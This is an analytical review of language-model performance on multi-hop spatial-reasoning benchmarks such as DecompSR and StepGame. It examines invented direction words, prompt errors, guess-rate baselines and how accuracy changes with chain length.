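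Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, 2025) tried to make translation more reliable by sampling several programs from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). They discarded any that clingo could not parse and used a statistical procedure to decide when the remaining set was likely to include a correct program. Accuracy improved substantially, but calibrating the procedure on a more varied set of stories did not help it work on much longer ones.

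Reading errors are too rare to explain the early fall in scores. Li and colleagues had the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 translate 1,000 StepGame stories of up to ten hops for a solver, and it mistranslated only two. When the model did the reasoning itself, it answered 22% of ten-hop stories correctly.

### Refusals and the strongest models

On chains of seven or more hops, o1 scored 4% or less, well below the guess rate. McPheat and colleagues found that it often declined to choose an answer, replying for example that the information was "insufficient to determine XHX's exact relation to XN", and they marked these replies as wrong. GPT-3.5 scored 12% at ten hops, but it could have reached that score by guessing, so the result does not show that it reasoned better than o1.

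McPheat and colleagues reject o1's refusals because clingo derives an answer to every story. But clingo's rules fix the length of each step, which the prompt's instructions leave out, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. Solved examples made refusals more common. At six hops, o1 scored 40% with no examples and 10% with five. They suggest that the examples encouraged o1 to express uncertainty.

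GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but McPheat and colleagues report that the accuracy of both dropped significantly at fifty hops and approached the guess rate at a hundred. They understate the reasoning models' accuracy when they say that every other model was near the guess rate by ten hops. At that length, o4-mini scored 52%, the smaller o3-mini 43% and DeepSeek-R1 34%.

### StepGame from 2022 to 2026

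Shi and colleagues built StepGame because neural networks had almost perfectly solved the spatial tasks in the earlier bAbI collection. Most of bAbI's test stories also appeared in its training set, every story used the same four names, and a model needed at most two sentences to answer a question. The same kinds of network struggled on StepGame, and their accuracy dropped sharply as the number of steps grew.

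In 2023, Yang, Ishay and Lee had GPT-3 translate StepGame stories for a solver and reached 88.3% accuracy at ten hops. They attributed most of the remaining errors to the data. Li and colleagues confirmed this by repairing or removing the faulty templates. Their solver then answered every story correctly when a simple template matcher did the translation.

More recent models do better on StepGame, but their accuracy still falls as the chain gets longer. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) tested GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta on the corrected version. They gave each model the same stories in several forms. In one, the model reduced the story to a list of plain relations and answered from the list. In another, a Python program used those relations to place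 the objects on a text grid, then kept only those the model had picked out as relevant to the question. The model answered from the grid.

| Model | Form of the story | 1 hop (%) | 2 hops (%) | 5 hops (%) | 10 hops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Original text | 99 | 92 | 79 | 58 |
| GPT-5.1 | List of relations | 100 | 93 | 57 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | Pruned grid | 92 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | Original text | 94 | 78 | 65 | 50 |
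| Qwen3-32B | List of relations | 89 | 77 | 58 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | Pruned grid | 92 | 90 | 86 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original text | 93 | 62 | 36 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | List of relations | 88 | 65 | 35 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Pruned grid | 92 | 92 | 87 | 82 |

The list of relations removes the varied wording but leaves the model to find each link and add the steps. It didn't help on long stories, and GPT-5.1 did considerably worse with it. Like the translation results, this suggests that the models' main difficulty on stories of this length is chaining and combining relations. The grid helped because the program had already chained and combined them. GPT-5.1's score of 84% with a grid shows that it can extract relations and read off positions, but not that it can combine ten steps.

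The grid also introduced errors. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 99% to 92% on one-hop stories, which have no relations to combine and where a mistake in extracting the relation could only do harm. Rajpal and colleagues therefore devised a method that uses the grid only when a story looks complex or the model's direct answer seems unreliable. With GPT-5.1, this method was 1.6 points more accurate than always using the grid, but it used 10.6% more tokens.

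GPT-5.1's score of 58% at ten hops from the original StepGame text is not comparable to the 52% that the older o4-mini scored on DecompSR, because StepGame's loops and randomly chosen questions turn many of its ten-hop stories into shorter problems. GPT-5.1 also attempted only 125 stories at each length, so chance could shift its score by about nine points.

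## Whether models learn the invented words before they reason with them

GPT-4o and o4-mini both answered 99% of the one-hop stories correctly in English. When McPheat and colleagues replaced the direction words with invented ones, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 37% and o4-mini's to 51%. One-hop stories require no chaining, but the gap between English and nonce accuracy is widest on them, at 62 points for GPT-4o and 48 for o4-mini.

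A model has to know what one or two invented words mean to answer a one-hop nonce story. Both models handle the rest of the task easily in English, so nearly all of the loss must come from the invented words.

McPheat and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's one-hop score as "some ability for systematic composition", which disappears at two hops. About half of the one-hop stories involve a small composition, because a diagonal takes two nonce words, but the other half need only one word. Cohn and Blackwell found in their own tests that models tend to write more about diagonals than about the four main directions, and they suggest treating a diagonal as a two-hop problem.

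The Hindi and Swedish versions of the stories give some idea of how much changing the words lowers performance when the new words were already in the model's training data.

| Direction words in one-hop stories | GPT-4o (%) | o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99 | 99 |
| Hindi | 96 | 95 |
| Swedish | 82 | 30 |
| Nonce | 37 | 51 |

Both models scored almost as well in Hindi as in English. In Swedish, however, o4-mini scored only 30%, which is lower than its nonce score. Unfamiliarity with the Swedish words for "left" and "right" is a very unlikely cause, and GPT-4o did well with the same prompt. From four hops on, o4-mini's Swedish scores were mostly below the guess rate, as they would be if the marking program did not recognise its answers. The program looks for a fixed answer line, and the Swedish prompt uses its own version of that line and compound labels such as "nedan-höger" (lower-right).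 The nonce stories keep the English answer format, so this problem is less likely to affect them, but the Swedish result shows that a low one-hop score can have causes other than unknown words.

### Twenty-five pairs of sentences and no dictionary

The model has to learn the nonce words from the worked examples in the familiarisation prompt. This prompt keeps the five solved stories of the default prompt and puts a nonce version before each one, which makes 25 pairs of sentences. A short line marks the two versions of each story as equivalent. McPheat and colleagues wanted to familiarise the model with the words "without giving direct translations", so they included no word list, but they made sure every nonce word appears in the prompt.

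The sentences keep their numbers and object names, so they are easy to pair up, but in two pairs the objects appear in reverse order. One English sentence has XIY directly above XGQ, while its nonce partner has XGQ to the "meanion" of XIY, so "meanion" corresponds to "below" even though the English sentence uses "above". The other pair involves a clock face, and its nonce sentence begins with a stray "If" left over from the English.

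The default prompt defines 12 o'clock and north as above, and so on. The familiarisation prompt leaves out these definitions, although four of its 25 English sentences use clock or compass directions. This probably matters little, since language models can already interpret clock positions.

A bigger difference is that the test story has no English version, while all five worked examples do. A model could answer the examples from the English alone, and none of them shows a nonce story solved without a translation. The model also has to work out the vocabulary again for every question, because each question starts a new session.

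### Decoding the eight words

The first example has one sentence, in which "absol voure" corresponds to lower-right. One of the words must mean "below" and the other "right", but this sentence alone doesn't determine which is which.

The second example uses "eliam voure" for upper-right. The two phrases both contain "voure" and both meanings include "right", so "voure" means right, "absol" means below and "eliam" means above. The same example uses "unclust" alone for left and "meanion writent" for lower-right.

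In the third example, "writent" alone means right and "meanion" alone means below, which settles how to read that phrase. In the fourth, "picited" alone means above and "absol imach" means lower-left. Since "absol" means below, "imach" must mean left. The fifth example introduces no new words.

"Imach" is the hardest to learn. Because it never stands alone, the model needs the meaning of "absol", which it gets by comparing "absol voure" with "eliam voure". The model has to make these inferences before it can read a one-hop story that uses "imach" alone.

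Each direction has one word of five letters and one of seven. The table shows how much evidence the prompt contains for each word.

| Meaning | Nonce word | Times alone | Times in a diagonal | Pairs that contradict the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | eliam | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Above | picited | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Below | absol | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Below | meanion | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Left | unclust | 2 | 2 | 1 |
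| Left | imach | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | voure | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Right | writent | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The words also follow a pattern that McPheat and colleagues do not mention. When a word stands alone, it appears in only one of the two sentence frames. In the prompt, things are "to the writent of" an object but "at" an object's "voure", never the reverse. "Eliam" and "meanion" take the same frame as "writent", while "picited" and "unclust" take the same frame as "voure". This leaves two gaps, which "absol" and "imach" would presumably fill.

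### Three pairs that disagree

Three of the 25 printed pairs do not match:

- "XEG is at XAE's voure" goes with an English sentence that puts XEG at XAE's 6 o'clock, which is below. Everywhere else, "voure" means right.
- "XDT is at XGX's meanion unclust" goes with "XDT is over XGX". The nonce phrase should mean lower-left.
- "XJV is at XEX's picited" goes with a sentence that puts XJV directly north-east of XEX. "Picited" should mean above, not upper-right.

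All three appear in both the November 2025 version and the current one. This reading is based on the prompt as printed, and McPheat and colleagues may have sent the models a different text.

Two of the mismatches don't change the example's answer. In the five-sentence story, the first object is at (2, 3) relative to the other if the solver follows the English and at (1, 2) if it follows the nonce words, and both positions are upper-right. In the nine-sentence story, the two positions are (−7, 0) and (−6, 0), both left.

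The seven-sentence story comes out differently. The table places XBK at the origin and follows the chain to XFY, the object in the question.

| Object | Nonce statement that places it | Position in the English story | Position in the nonce story |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBK | Starting point | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| XGX | XBK is to its writent | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| XDT | It is at XGX's meanion unclust | (−1, 1) | (−2, −1) |
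| XIC | It is to the absol imach of XDT | (−2, 0) | (−3, −2) |
| XBD | XIC is at its picited | (−2, −1) | (−3, −3) |
| XFT | XBD is to its absol voure | (−3, 0) | (−4, −2) |
| XDV | XFT is at its picited writent | (−4, −1) | (−5, −3) |
| XFY | XDV is to its meanion | (−4, 0) | (−5, −2) |

In the English story, XFY is level with XBK and four units to its left, so the stated answer, "left", is correct. In the nonce story, XFY is also two units lower, so the answer should be "lower-left". A model that had learned the vocabulary perfectly would therefore contradict one of its five solved examples.

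No dictionary with one meaning per word fits all 25 pairs, because "picited" appears alone twice, once meaning "above" and once meaning "upper-right". A solver that chose the meaning that fits the most pairs for each word could still recover all eight meanings. "Voure", for example, fits "right" in five of its six appearances. But the evidence for "picited" is weak, because only one other pair, in which "picited writent" means "upper-right", breaks the tie.

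The 6 o'clock mismatch occurs in the sentence frame where the pattern of the other words suggests "absol" should appear. If "absol" belongs there, the mistake also removed the only sentence in which a model could have seen that word alone.

McPheat and colleagues do not mention the mismatches or report a run with a corrected prompt, so the effect on the scores is unknown. If the program that writes the test stories makes the same mistakes, roughly one test sentence in eight could be wrong, and a perfect decoder would score about 88% on one-hop stories. This would explain only a small part of the drop to 37% or 51%. If the mistakes are only in the prompt, their effect could be smaller or larger than this, depending on how a model handles contradictory examples.

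The Swedish prompt also contains a mistake. The last sentence of its longest example puts an object in the upper-left corner, where the English has the lower-left, so the stated answer, "left", is wrong. GPT-4o still scored 82% on one-hop stories with this prompt, so one wrong example does not necessarily confuse it. But GPT-4o already knew Swedish, whereas it can learn what the nonce words mean only from the nonce pairs.

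### What the one-hop scores amount to

Some correct answers are probably lucky guesses. If a model knows a fraction q of the phrases and guesses the rest, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/8. On this assumption, GPT-4o knew about 28% of the phrases and o4-mini about 44%.

These figures are low even for rote learning. A solver could memorise each phrase in the prompt whole, without splitting diagonals into their two words, like the tourist with the phrase book in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The prompt contains six of the eight words standing alone and seven of the sixteen possible diagonal phrases. If the test stories used all the words and phrases equally often, and the solver guessed whenever it met a phrase it had not seen, it would score about 58%, even allowing for the mismatched pairs. It would do much better if the test stories used only phrases from the prompt.

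GPT-4o scored far below this. o4-mini was about seven points below, a gap about as large as chance could produce in a single run of 200 stories. At one hop, GPT-4o often could not use phrases that the prompt had already paired with their translations, which is a more basic problem than failing to recombine familiar parts in new ways.

McPheat and colleagues do not report how much each model wrote about the nonce stories, but it can be estimated from their totals. The English and nonce runs together produced 26.9 million output tokens. o4-mini's three English runs account for about 14.2 million of these, based on the published averages for each hop count. GPT-4o's tokens cost more than o4-mini's, so the total bill can be used to estimate GPT-4o's share, which is only about 0.14 million. This leaves roughly 12.5 million tokens for o4-mini's single run through 2,600 nonce stories, or about 4,800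 per story, compared with 1,800 per English story, averaged over all lengths.

o4-mini wrote more than two and a half times as much when the direction words were invented, and much of the extra text was presumably spent decoding them. GPT-4o wrote about 11 tokens per nonce story, which is enough for an answer but not for intermediate steps. It had to work out the meaning of a new sentence from the 25 pairs without writing anything down, and it could not do this reliably.

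The result for o4-mini is harder to explain. It had room to write out the whole dictionary but answered only half of the one-hop stories correctly. The contradictory pairs may have misled it, or it may have settled on wrong meanings early on. Its wrong answers might show which, but McPheat and colleagues do not break down the nonce errors.

### When the prompt defines the invented words

Cohn and Blackwell, who co-wrote DecompSR, also wrote QSTRBench (May 2026), which uses invented words in a different way. Its questions concern small, fixed sets of relations in space or time. One set, RCC-8, has eight relations between regions, such as being separate, touching, partly overlapping or coinciding. A typical question gives the relation between x and y and the relation between y and z, then asks for every relation that could hold between x and z. An answer counts as correct only if the list is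 exactly right. RCC-8 has 255 possible lists, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right.

In the nonce version, the relations have names such as "asharge", "veniend" and "mustide", and the prompt defines each one in an English sentence. For example, asharge(x,y) means that x and y are disconnected. The prompt also leaves out the name RCC-8, which makes it harder for a model to rely on what it remembers from training.

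Cohn and Blackwell tested this version only on OpenAI's o1, with funding from Microsoft, because running it on every model would have cost too much. Across six sets of relations, the largest with 25 members, accuracy was generally similar whether the names were symbols, English words or nonce words. On a set of 22 relations between regions, o1 did best with the nonce names. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that the unfamiliar names may have forced it to reason instead of relying on memory.

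Two other RCC-8 experiments show what o1 could and could not do with new names:

- **Swapped names.** The prompt gave the standard labels to the wrong relations. PO, which normally means partial overlap, now meant disconnected, and so on. o1 scored 80%. When the prompt named RCC-8 and defined nothing, it scored 81%.
- **Nonce names with diagrams only.** The prompt defined each nonce name by a row of letters, such as XXBBYY for partial overlap, where B marks the space that both regions occupy. o1 scored 53%.

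The swapped names are a demanding test of learning words from a prompt, because o1 had to override what it knew as well as learn something new. Cohn and Blackwell point out that o1 may have reasoned from the definitions or recognised their wording from the published literature. Either way, it matched a new label to the right relation after one sentence of explanation.

The result with diagrams shows that nonce names can lower accuracy when a model has to infer their meaning indirectly, as it does in DecompSR. But the names may not account for the whole drop to 53%, because the diagrams are one-dimensional, whereas RCC-8 covers regions of any dimension. Suppose two regions each touch a third without overlapping it. In a plane, the two could be apart, touch, partly overlap or coincide, or one could lie inside the other against its edge. On a line, two unbroken segments that each touch the end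 of a third can't partly overlap or merely touch each other. A model that took the diagrams literally would leave out these two possibilities and be marked wrong, even if it had learned every name.

Names also affected which questions o1 got wrong, even when its overall accuracy was similar with words, symbols and nonce names.

The two studies are not directly comparable, because McPheat and colleagues did not run o1 on nonce stories, and Cohn and Blackwell did not run the extended set of prompts on GPT-4o or o4-mini. QSTRBench questions also combine at most two relations, and models answer them in the nonce names, so they never have to translate back into English. Still, o1 coped with as many as 25 invented names when the prompt defined them, while o4-mini often failed with eight words that it had to decode. Repeating the DecompSR test with the eight words defined at the top of the prompt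 would show how much of the one-hop gap comes from decoding.

### How models read unfamiliar words

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed list before a language model receives it. Common words are usually one token, while rare or invented words usually become several. The model therefore receives a nonce word as fragments whose usual meanings have nothing to do with direction.

Cohn and Blackwell suspect that splitting relation names into several tokens makes reasoning harder, though they did not test this. With the tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the standard RCC-8 names average 1.75 tokens, and one name in the set of 22 relations takes nine. Models also misspelled the names. For example, o4-mini answered "TPPPi" instead of "TPPi". Ten of the 33 model configurations sometimes gave invalid names or ignored the instructions on how to answer.

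Length could also explain why o1 did best with nonce names on the set of 22 relations. Each nonce name has seven letters and so at most seven tokens, fewer than the longest standard names.

DecompSR's nonce words have only five or seven letters. The final answer is in English, so a misspelled nonce word could not directly make the answer wrong, though it could still cause errors in o4-mini's written reasoning.

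Fragments and spellings also bring associations with them. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, studied how GPT-J, an older model whose training text is public, turns invented adjectives into nouns. They made 200 adjectives absent from that text, such as "pepulative", and compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the endings "-ity" and "-ness". The rules that best fit the training data favour "pepulativity". GPT-J gave "pepulativeness" the higher probability, probably because similar words are common in its training text, where "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times.

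For the two types of adjective that take both endings, a model based on similarity to known words matched GPT-J's choices about 70% of the time, compared with about 66% for the best rule-based models. The newer GPT-4 was no closer to human judgement. It matched the majority of 22 native speakers only 44% of the time for one type and 40% for the other, below the 50% expected by chance.

This study was about word endings, not about learning meanings from examples, and both models are old. But it suggests that language models bring existing associations to invented words. "Writent" looks like "written", and "picited" looks like "recited". Two of DecompSR's words are existing names: Absol is a Pokémon, and Eliam is Bathsheba's father in the Bible. None of these associations helps a model find a direction, and they may compete with the little evidence in the prompt.

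However, unfamiliar spelling does little harm by itself. Both models coped well with nonce object names, and accuracy barely changed when McPheat and colleagues used men's names, women's names or British cities instead. They made the nonce names by chaining three-letter sequences from *Pride and Prejudice*, and discarded any that were fewer than two letter changes away from an English word. They ran GPT-4o on the stories three times, both with and without worked examples, and o4-mini once.

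Nonce object names are as unfamiliar as nonce direction words, and a tokeniser splits them in the same way, but a model never has to learn what they mean. Comparing them with the default codes has a weakness, because codes such as XJX are probably several tokens long too. But common first names, many of which are probably single tokens, gave the models no clear advantage either.

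## How the gap between English and invented words changes with chain length

For GPT-4o and o4-mini, the gap between English and nonce scores is widest at one hop and mostly shrinks as the chain grows. If the models could read invented words such as "voure" but not combine them, the gap would instead start small and widen with each added link.

McPheat and colleagues give both models' accuracy at all thirteen lengths. The gaps are in percentage points.

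| Hops | GPT-4o, English (%) | GPT-4o, nonce (%) | Gap | o4-mini, English (%) | o4-mini, nonce (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 37 | 62 | 99 | 51 | 48 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | 46 | 83 | 38 | 45 |
| 3 | 35 | 14 | 21 | 75 | 42 | 33 |
| 4 | 29 | 16 | 13 | 70 | 34 | 36 |
| 5 | 29 | 14 | 15 | 65 | 34 | 31 |
| 6 | 27 | 15 | 12 | 62 | 31 | 31 |
| 7 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 59 | 29 | 30 |
| 8 | 22 | 17 | 5 | 58 | 28 | 30 |
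| 9 | 19 | 14 | 5 | 52 | 28 | 24 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 11 | 52 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 14 | −7 |

Because o4-mini's nonce scores come from a single run, chance can move each of them by four to seven points in either direction. A gap combines the errors of two scores, so o4-mini's gaps in the middle of the table are uncertain by about nine points. Its rise from 38% at two hops to 42% at three is well within that margin.

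### Three ways to measure the gap

When measured by subtracting one score from the other, o4-mini's gap between English and invented words appears to shrink as chains grow longer, from 48 points at one hop to 16 at twenty.

In division, by contrast, the ratio of o4-mini's nonce accuracy to its English accuracy changes little as the chains grow longer. It is 0.52 at one hop and stays between 0.46 and 0.56 at every length up to twenty hops, so the model gets about half as many answers right in nonce words as in English.

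Both measures count lucky guesses as correct answers. Correcting both scores for guessing, as in the one-hop estimates of how many phrases each model knew, gives a ratio of (N − 12.5) / (E − 12.5), where N and E are the nonce and English scores in percent. The correction isn't useful for the subtracted gap, because it multiplies every difference by 8/7.

| Hops | GPT-4o, ratio | GPT-4o, corrected ratio | o4-mini, ratio | o4-mini, corrected ratio |
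|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.48 | below 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.59 | below 0 |
| 100 | 0.73 | below 0 | 2.00 | no meaning |

GPT-4o's accuracy on nonce words drops to 14% at two hops and averages 14% over the twelve lengths from there to a hundred. Because it has almost no room to fall after the first hop, the gap can close only through a drop in English accuracy. The subtracted gap shrinks from 62 points to nothing by twenty hops, and the plain ratio climbs from 0.37 to 1, so both wrongly suggest that GPT-4o gets better at handling the invented words as the stories get longer. The corrected ratio captures the decline at short lengths, where it drops from 0.28 to 0.03. On longer stories it divides one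 tiny number by another and swings widely, from 0.47 at eight hops to −0.29 at ten.

The corrected ratio for o4-mini falls from 0.45 at one hop to 0.32 at twenty. The fall may be noise, since sampling error at twenty hops allows anything from about 0.1 to 0.6. The correction may also be wrong for this model. It assumes that a model guesses when it does not know the answer, but o4-mini scored only 7% on English stories of a hundred hops, which is unlikely to be as low as that if it were guessing at random. Some of its replies were probably not directions, like the refusals that McPheat and colleagues found in o1. If o4-mini never guessed, the plain ratio would be the right one. Over most of the range, its performance on invented words is therefore between 0.35 and 0.5 of its performance in English.

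### Where the two scores meet

McPheat and colleagues write that nonce performance "remains lower than English results even at the higher values of k" (20, 50 and 100 hops), as it does at shorter lengths. They count this as evidence that language models lack systematicity. The quotation comes from the November 2025 version of their work, which had nonce scores for GPT-4o only.

Two results in the paper's table contradict this claim. At twenty hops, GPT-4o scored 15% on both kinds of story, a tie that also appeared in the 2025 version. At a hundred hops, o4-mini scored 14% on the nonce stories and 7% on the English ones. That reversal is a little larger than chance would usually produce, but it reflects the English score, which is below the guess rate, more than any skill with invented words.

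In the remaining long comparisons, GPT-4o has two gaps of 4 points, and o4-mini has gaps of 16 and 7 points. At fifty hops, GPT-4o's nonce scores had a standard deviation of five points between runs, which is larger than the gap. The 7-point gap is borderline and could be due to chance. Only o4-mini's 16-point gap at twenty hops is clearly real, so only one of the six comparisons at these lengths supports the claim with any confidence.

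The absence of a gap at these lengths is no more informative, because two models that both guess will score the same however much their abilities differ on shorter stories. For example, in Pashby's experiment with family relations, described at the end of this section, one model did slightly better with invented words than with English on questions about great-aunts and great-uncles, because its English accuracy on them was already at the bottom of the scale.

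### Why 12.5% is too low a floor

A model that favours diagonal answers can beat the 12.5% guess rate without using the story, because long walks rarely end directly above, below or beside their starting point.

Of the eight possible steps in the walk, three move right, three move left and two leave the horizontal position unchanged. The horizontal change per step has a mean of 0 and a variance of 6/8, or 0.75. Treating the steps as independent, the variance after 100 steps is 75 and the standard deviation is √75, or about 8.7. The total horizontal change approximately follows a bell curve, so the probability that it is exactly zero is about 1 / (8.7 × √(2π)), or 4.6%. The vertical total has the same probability of being zero, so the chance that neither is zero is about 0.954 × 0.954, or 91%.

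By symmetry, the four diagonals each account for a quarter of that 91%. At a hundred hops, always answering "upper-right" would therefore be right about 23% of the time, and always answering "above" about 2%. DecompSR's walks never return to a point, which spreads them out more and raises the 23% slightly. The estimate would be wrong if McPheat and colleagues balanced the answers after generating the walks, but they don't describe doing so.

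The advantage of always naming the same diagonal grows with chain length. At two hops, 28 of the 56 possible walks end on a diagonal, so all eight answers are equally likely and any fixed answer scores 12.5%. Naming the same diagonal every time scores about 19% at ten hops, 20% at twenty and 22% at fifty.

A model that picks at random among the four diagonals scores as well as one that always names the same diagonal, and a model that merely leans towards diagonals gets part of the advantage. GPT-4o's 15% on English stories of a hundred hops is what a blind guesser would score if it named a diagonal 62% of the time. Its 11% on nonce stories is what a blind guesser would score if it did so 43% of the time. The 4-point gap could therefore come entirely from a change in which directions GPT-4o tends to name, with no difference in what it understood.

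Cohn and Blackwell considered a baseline of this kind for QSTRBench. Some of its questions ask for the converse of a relation, which is how y relates to x given how x relates to y. A model that repeated the given relation would be right for four of the eight relations in RCC-8, far above the one-in-eight guess rate. Cohn and Blackwell confirmed that the models they tested did much better than this baseline. McPheat and colleagues compare their scores only with the guess rate of 12.5%.

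The higher floor affects o4-mini too. It scored 20% on nonce stories at twenty hops, no better than it would have by guessing only diagonals. It probably was not guessing that way, since it scored only 10% at fifty hops, where that strategy would have scored 22%. A count of how often it gave each of the eight answers would settle this, but McPheat and colleagues do not publish one. Until someone does, only the nonce scores up to ten hops are worth interpreting.

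### A one-off cost or a cost at every hop

Over those shorter lengths, o4-mini's ratio of nonce accuracy to English accuracy stays steady. If the model had to decode the invented words afresh at each hop, succeeded 52% of the time, and got the whole story wrong after a single failure, the ratio would be 0.52 at one hop, 0.27 at two, 0.14 at three and about 0.001 at ten. The measured ratio at ten hops is 0.50.

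If nonce words add difficulty only at the start, the ratio of nonce to English accuracy would stay the same as chains grow longer. On this hypothesis, o4-mini works out the vocabulary once, early in its written reasoning, and either succeeds or fails for the whole story. When it succeeds, it solves the chain as well as it would in English. If it succeeds about half the time, nonce accuracy will be about half of English accuracy at every length.

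The contrast is less sharp than these figures suggest, because DecompSR scores only the final direction, and a solver can misread a step and still get that right. On a two-hop story, a solver that reads one step correctly and replaces the other with a random direction still gives the right answer a quarter of the time. On long stories, the misread steps partly cancel out. Suppose a solver adds perfectly but knows only a fraction q of the steps and reads the others at random, independently at each hop. The position it calculates then has a correlation of q with the true one, and as the chain grows, the chance that both coordinates have the right sign approaches (1/2 + arcsin(q)/π)², with the angle in radians. For q = 0.44, the share of phrases that o4-mini seems to have known at one hop, the solver would get about 42% of long stories right.

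The table compares three accounts with o4-mini's measured nonce scores. All three use the model's one-hop nonce score and its English score at each length, and assume that the model guesses when it fails. The figures in the "errors can cancel" column are approximate.

| Hops | Measured (%) | One-off cost (%) | Cost at every hop, errors can cancel (%) | Cost at every hop, any error fatal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
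| 2 | 38 | 44 | 31 | 26 |
| 3 | 42 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| 5 | 34 | 36 | 25 | 13 |
| 10 | 26 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 23 | 19 | 13 |
| Average, 2 to 10 | 32 | 35 | 25 | 15 |

The average covers 1,800 stories, so its sampling error is only about two points. Every prediction starts from the one-hop score, which is less certain, and its error alone could move the prediction for a one-off loss of accuracy by about four points. The data are therefore compatible with a one-off loss. They are not compatible with errors at every hop that always make the final answer wrong. Errors that can cancel each other fit poorly, mainly because o4-mini did much better at three to five hops than that account predicts. At twenty hops, the predictions for a one-off loss and for cancelling errors differ by only four points, and the measured score lies between them.

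This remains a hypothesis, because each of o4-mini's nonce scores comes from one run, and flaws in the prompt could have changed all of them. The hypothesis also requires the model to learn nearly all of the vocabulary or hardly any of it. If the model usually learned about half of the words, it would often know every word in a one-hop story. A ten-hop story uses most of the eight invented words, so the ratio would fall as the stories grew longer.

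GPT-4o does not show the same pattern. It scored 14% on two-hop nonce stories. It would have scored about 26% if the nonce words lowered its accuracy only once per story, and 16%, which is much closer, if they added a chance of a fatal error at each hop. GPT-4o writes only its answer, so it must work out each word's meaning while it combines the steps. Written reasoning may be what limits the loss to once per story, though the two models differ in many other ways.

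The amount o4-mini writes could test whether it decodes the nonce words once or at every hop. The extra text it writes on nonce stories, compared with English ones, should be about the same at one hop as at ten if it decodes the words once, and should grow with the chain if it decodes them at every hop. McPheat and colleagues give no token counts by length for the nonce stories. Repeating the nonce run of 2,600 stories would cost about $60, based on OpenAI's prices and the token use implied by their totals.

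### Room to write in a different task

An experiment on family relations supports the idea that written reasoning can make up for the difficulty of unfamiliar words. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, built 500 puzzles and wrote each one in two versions. One uses ordinary words, as in "Ben is a parent of Eric", and the other uses invented relation names such as "nuk" and "wug", which the prompt defines in plain English. Both versions have the same question and the same English answer, such as "aunt".

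When the models answered without visible reasoning, all four did better on the ordinary version. The gap was 35.6 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 26.6 and 12.0 points for two versions of Google's Gemma 4, and 5.4 points for the larger Qwen3.8-Max. Pashby then allowed the models up to 512 tokens of reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.6% on the ordinary version and 84.8% on the invented one, and both Gemma models scored above 98% on each. Most of the improvement was on the invented version. Qwen3.8-27B gained 45 points there and 11 on the ordinary version, measured from an earlier run with reasoning switched off in which it sometimes wrote out steps anyway.

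When limited to 32 tokens of reasoning, all four models did worse on the invented version than with reasoning switched off. Pashby cautions that the limit may have cut the models off partway through their reasoning, so the result does not necessarily mean that a little reasoning is harmful.

The gap also varied by relation. For the smaller Gemma model, which answered without reasoning, it was 2.9 points on grandchildren and 51.5 on great-aunts and great-uncles. A grandchild is two parent links away, while a great-aunt is two parent links and a sibling link away, so the difference is consistent with invented words having lowered accuracy at each hop. The comparison is loose because the relations differ in more than length and the puzzles don't include a series with increasing numbers of hops. Qwen3.8-27B's gap on great-aunts and great-uncles was −4.5 points because of the floor effect described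 earlier.

Pashby's prompts define the invented words, while DecompSR's prompt leaves the model to infer their meanings, so Pashby's experiment does not show that 512 tokens would be enough for DecompSR's invented words, such as "voure". On the nonce stories, o4-mini wrote far more than 512 tokens on average and still got half of the one-hop stories wrong.

### Newer models

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no results on DecompSR's nonce stories for any model newer than o4-mini, so it is unknown whether the gap persists in current models or how it changes with chain length.

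The closest recent test is *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Jiang and Zhai put between 4 and 1,024 named people in a line, described each neighbouring pair in a sentence such as "Amy is in front of Bob", shuffled the sentences, and asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. They also made a second version of each puzzle, reversing some sentences without changing their meaning ("Bob is behind Amy"). They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, the smaller versions of both, and two Qwen3.5 models, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum.

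With invented direction words, accuracy on the reversed version was 54.6%, barely better than chance. Jiang and Zhai also measured how often a model gave the same answer to both versions, correcting for the agreement that its general tendency to say yes or no would produce. On this scale, where 0 is no agreement beyond that tendency and 1 is perfect agreement, no model scored above 0.03 with the invented direction words, even though the prompt explained how each word related to its opposite. Qwen3.5-27B did far better with invented comparatives, words that work like "taller", scoring 87.1%. Invented words are therefore not always a serious obstacle, but invented directions seem to be especially hard.

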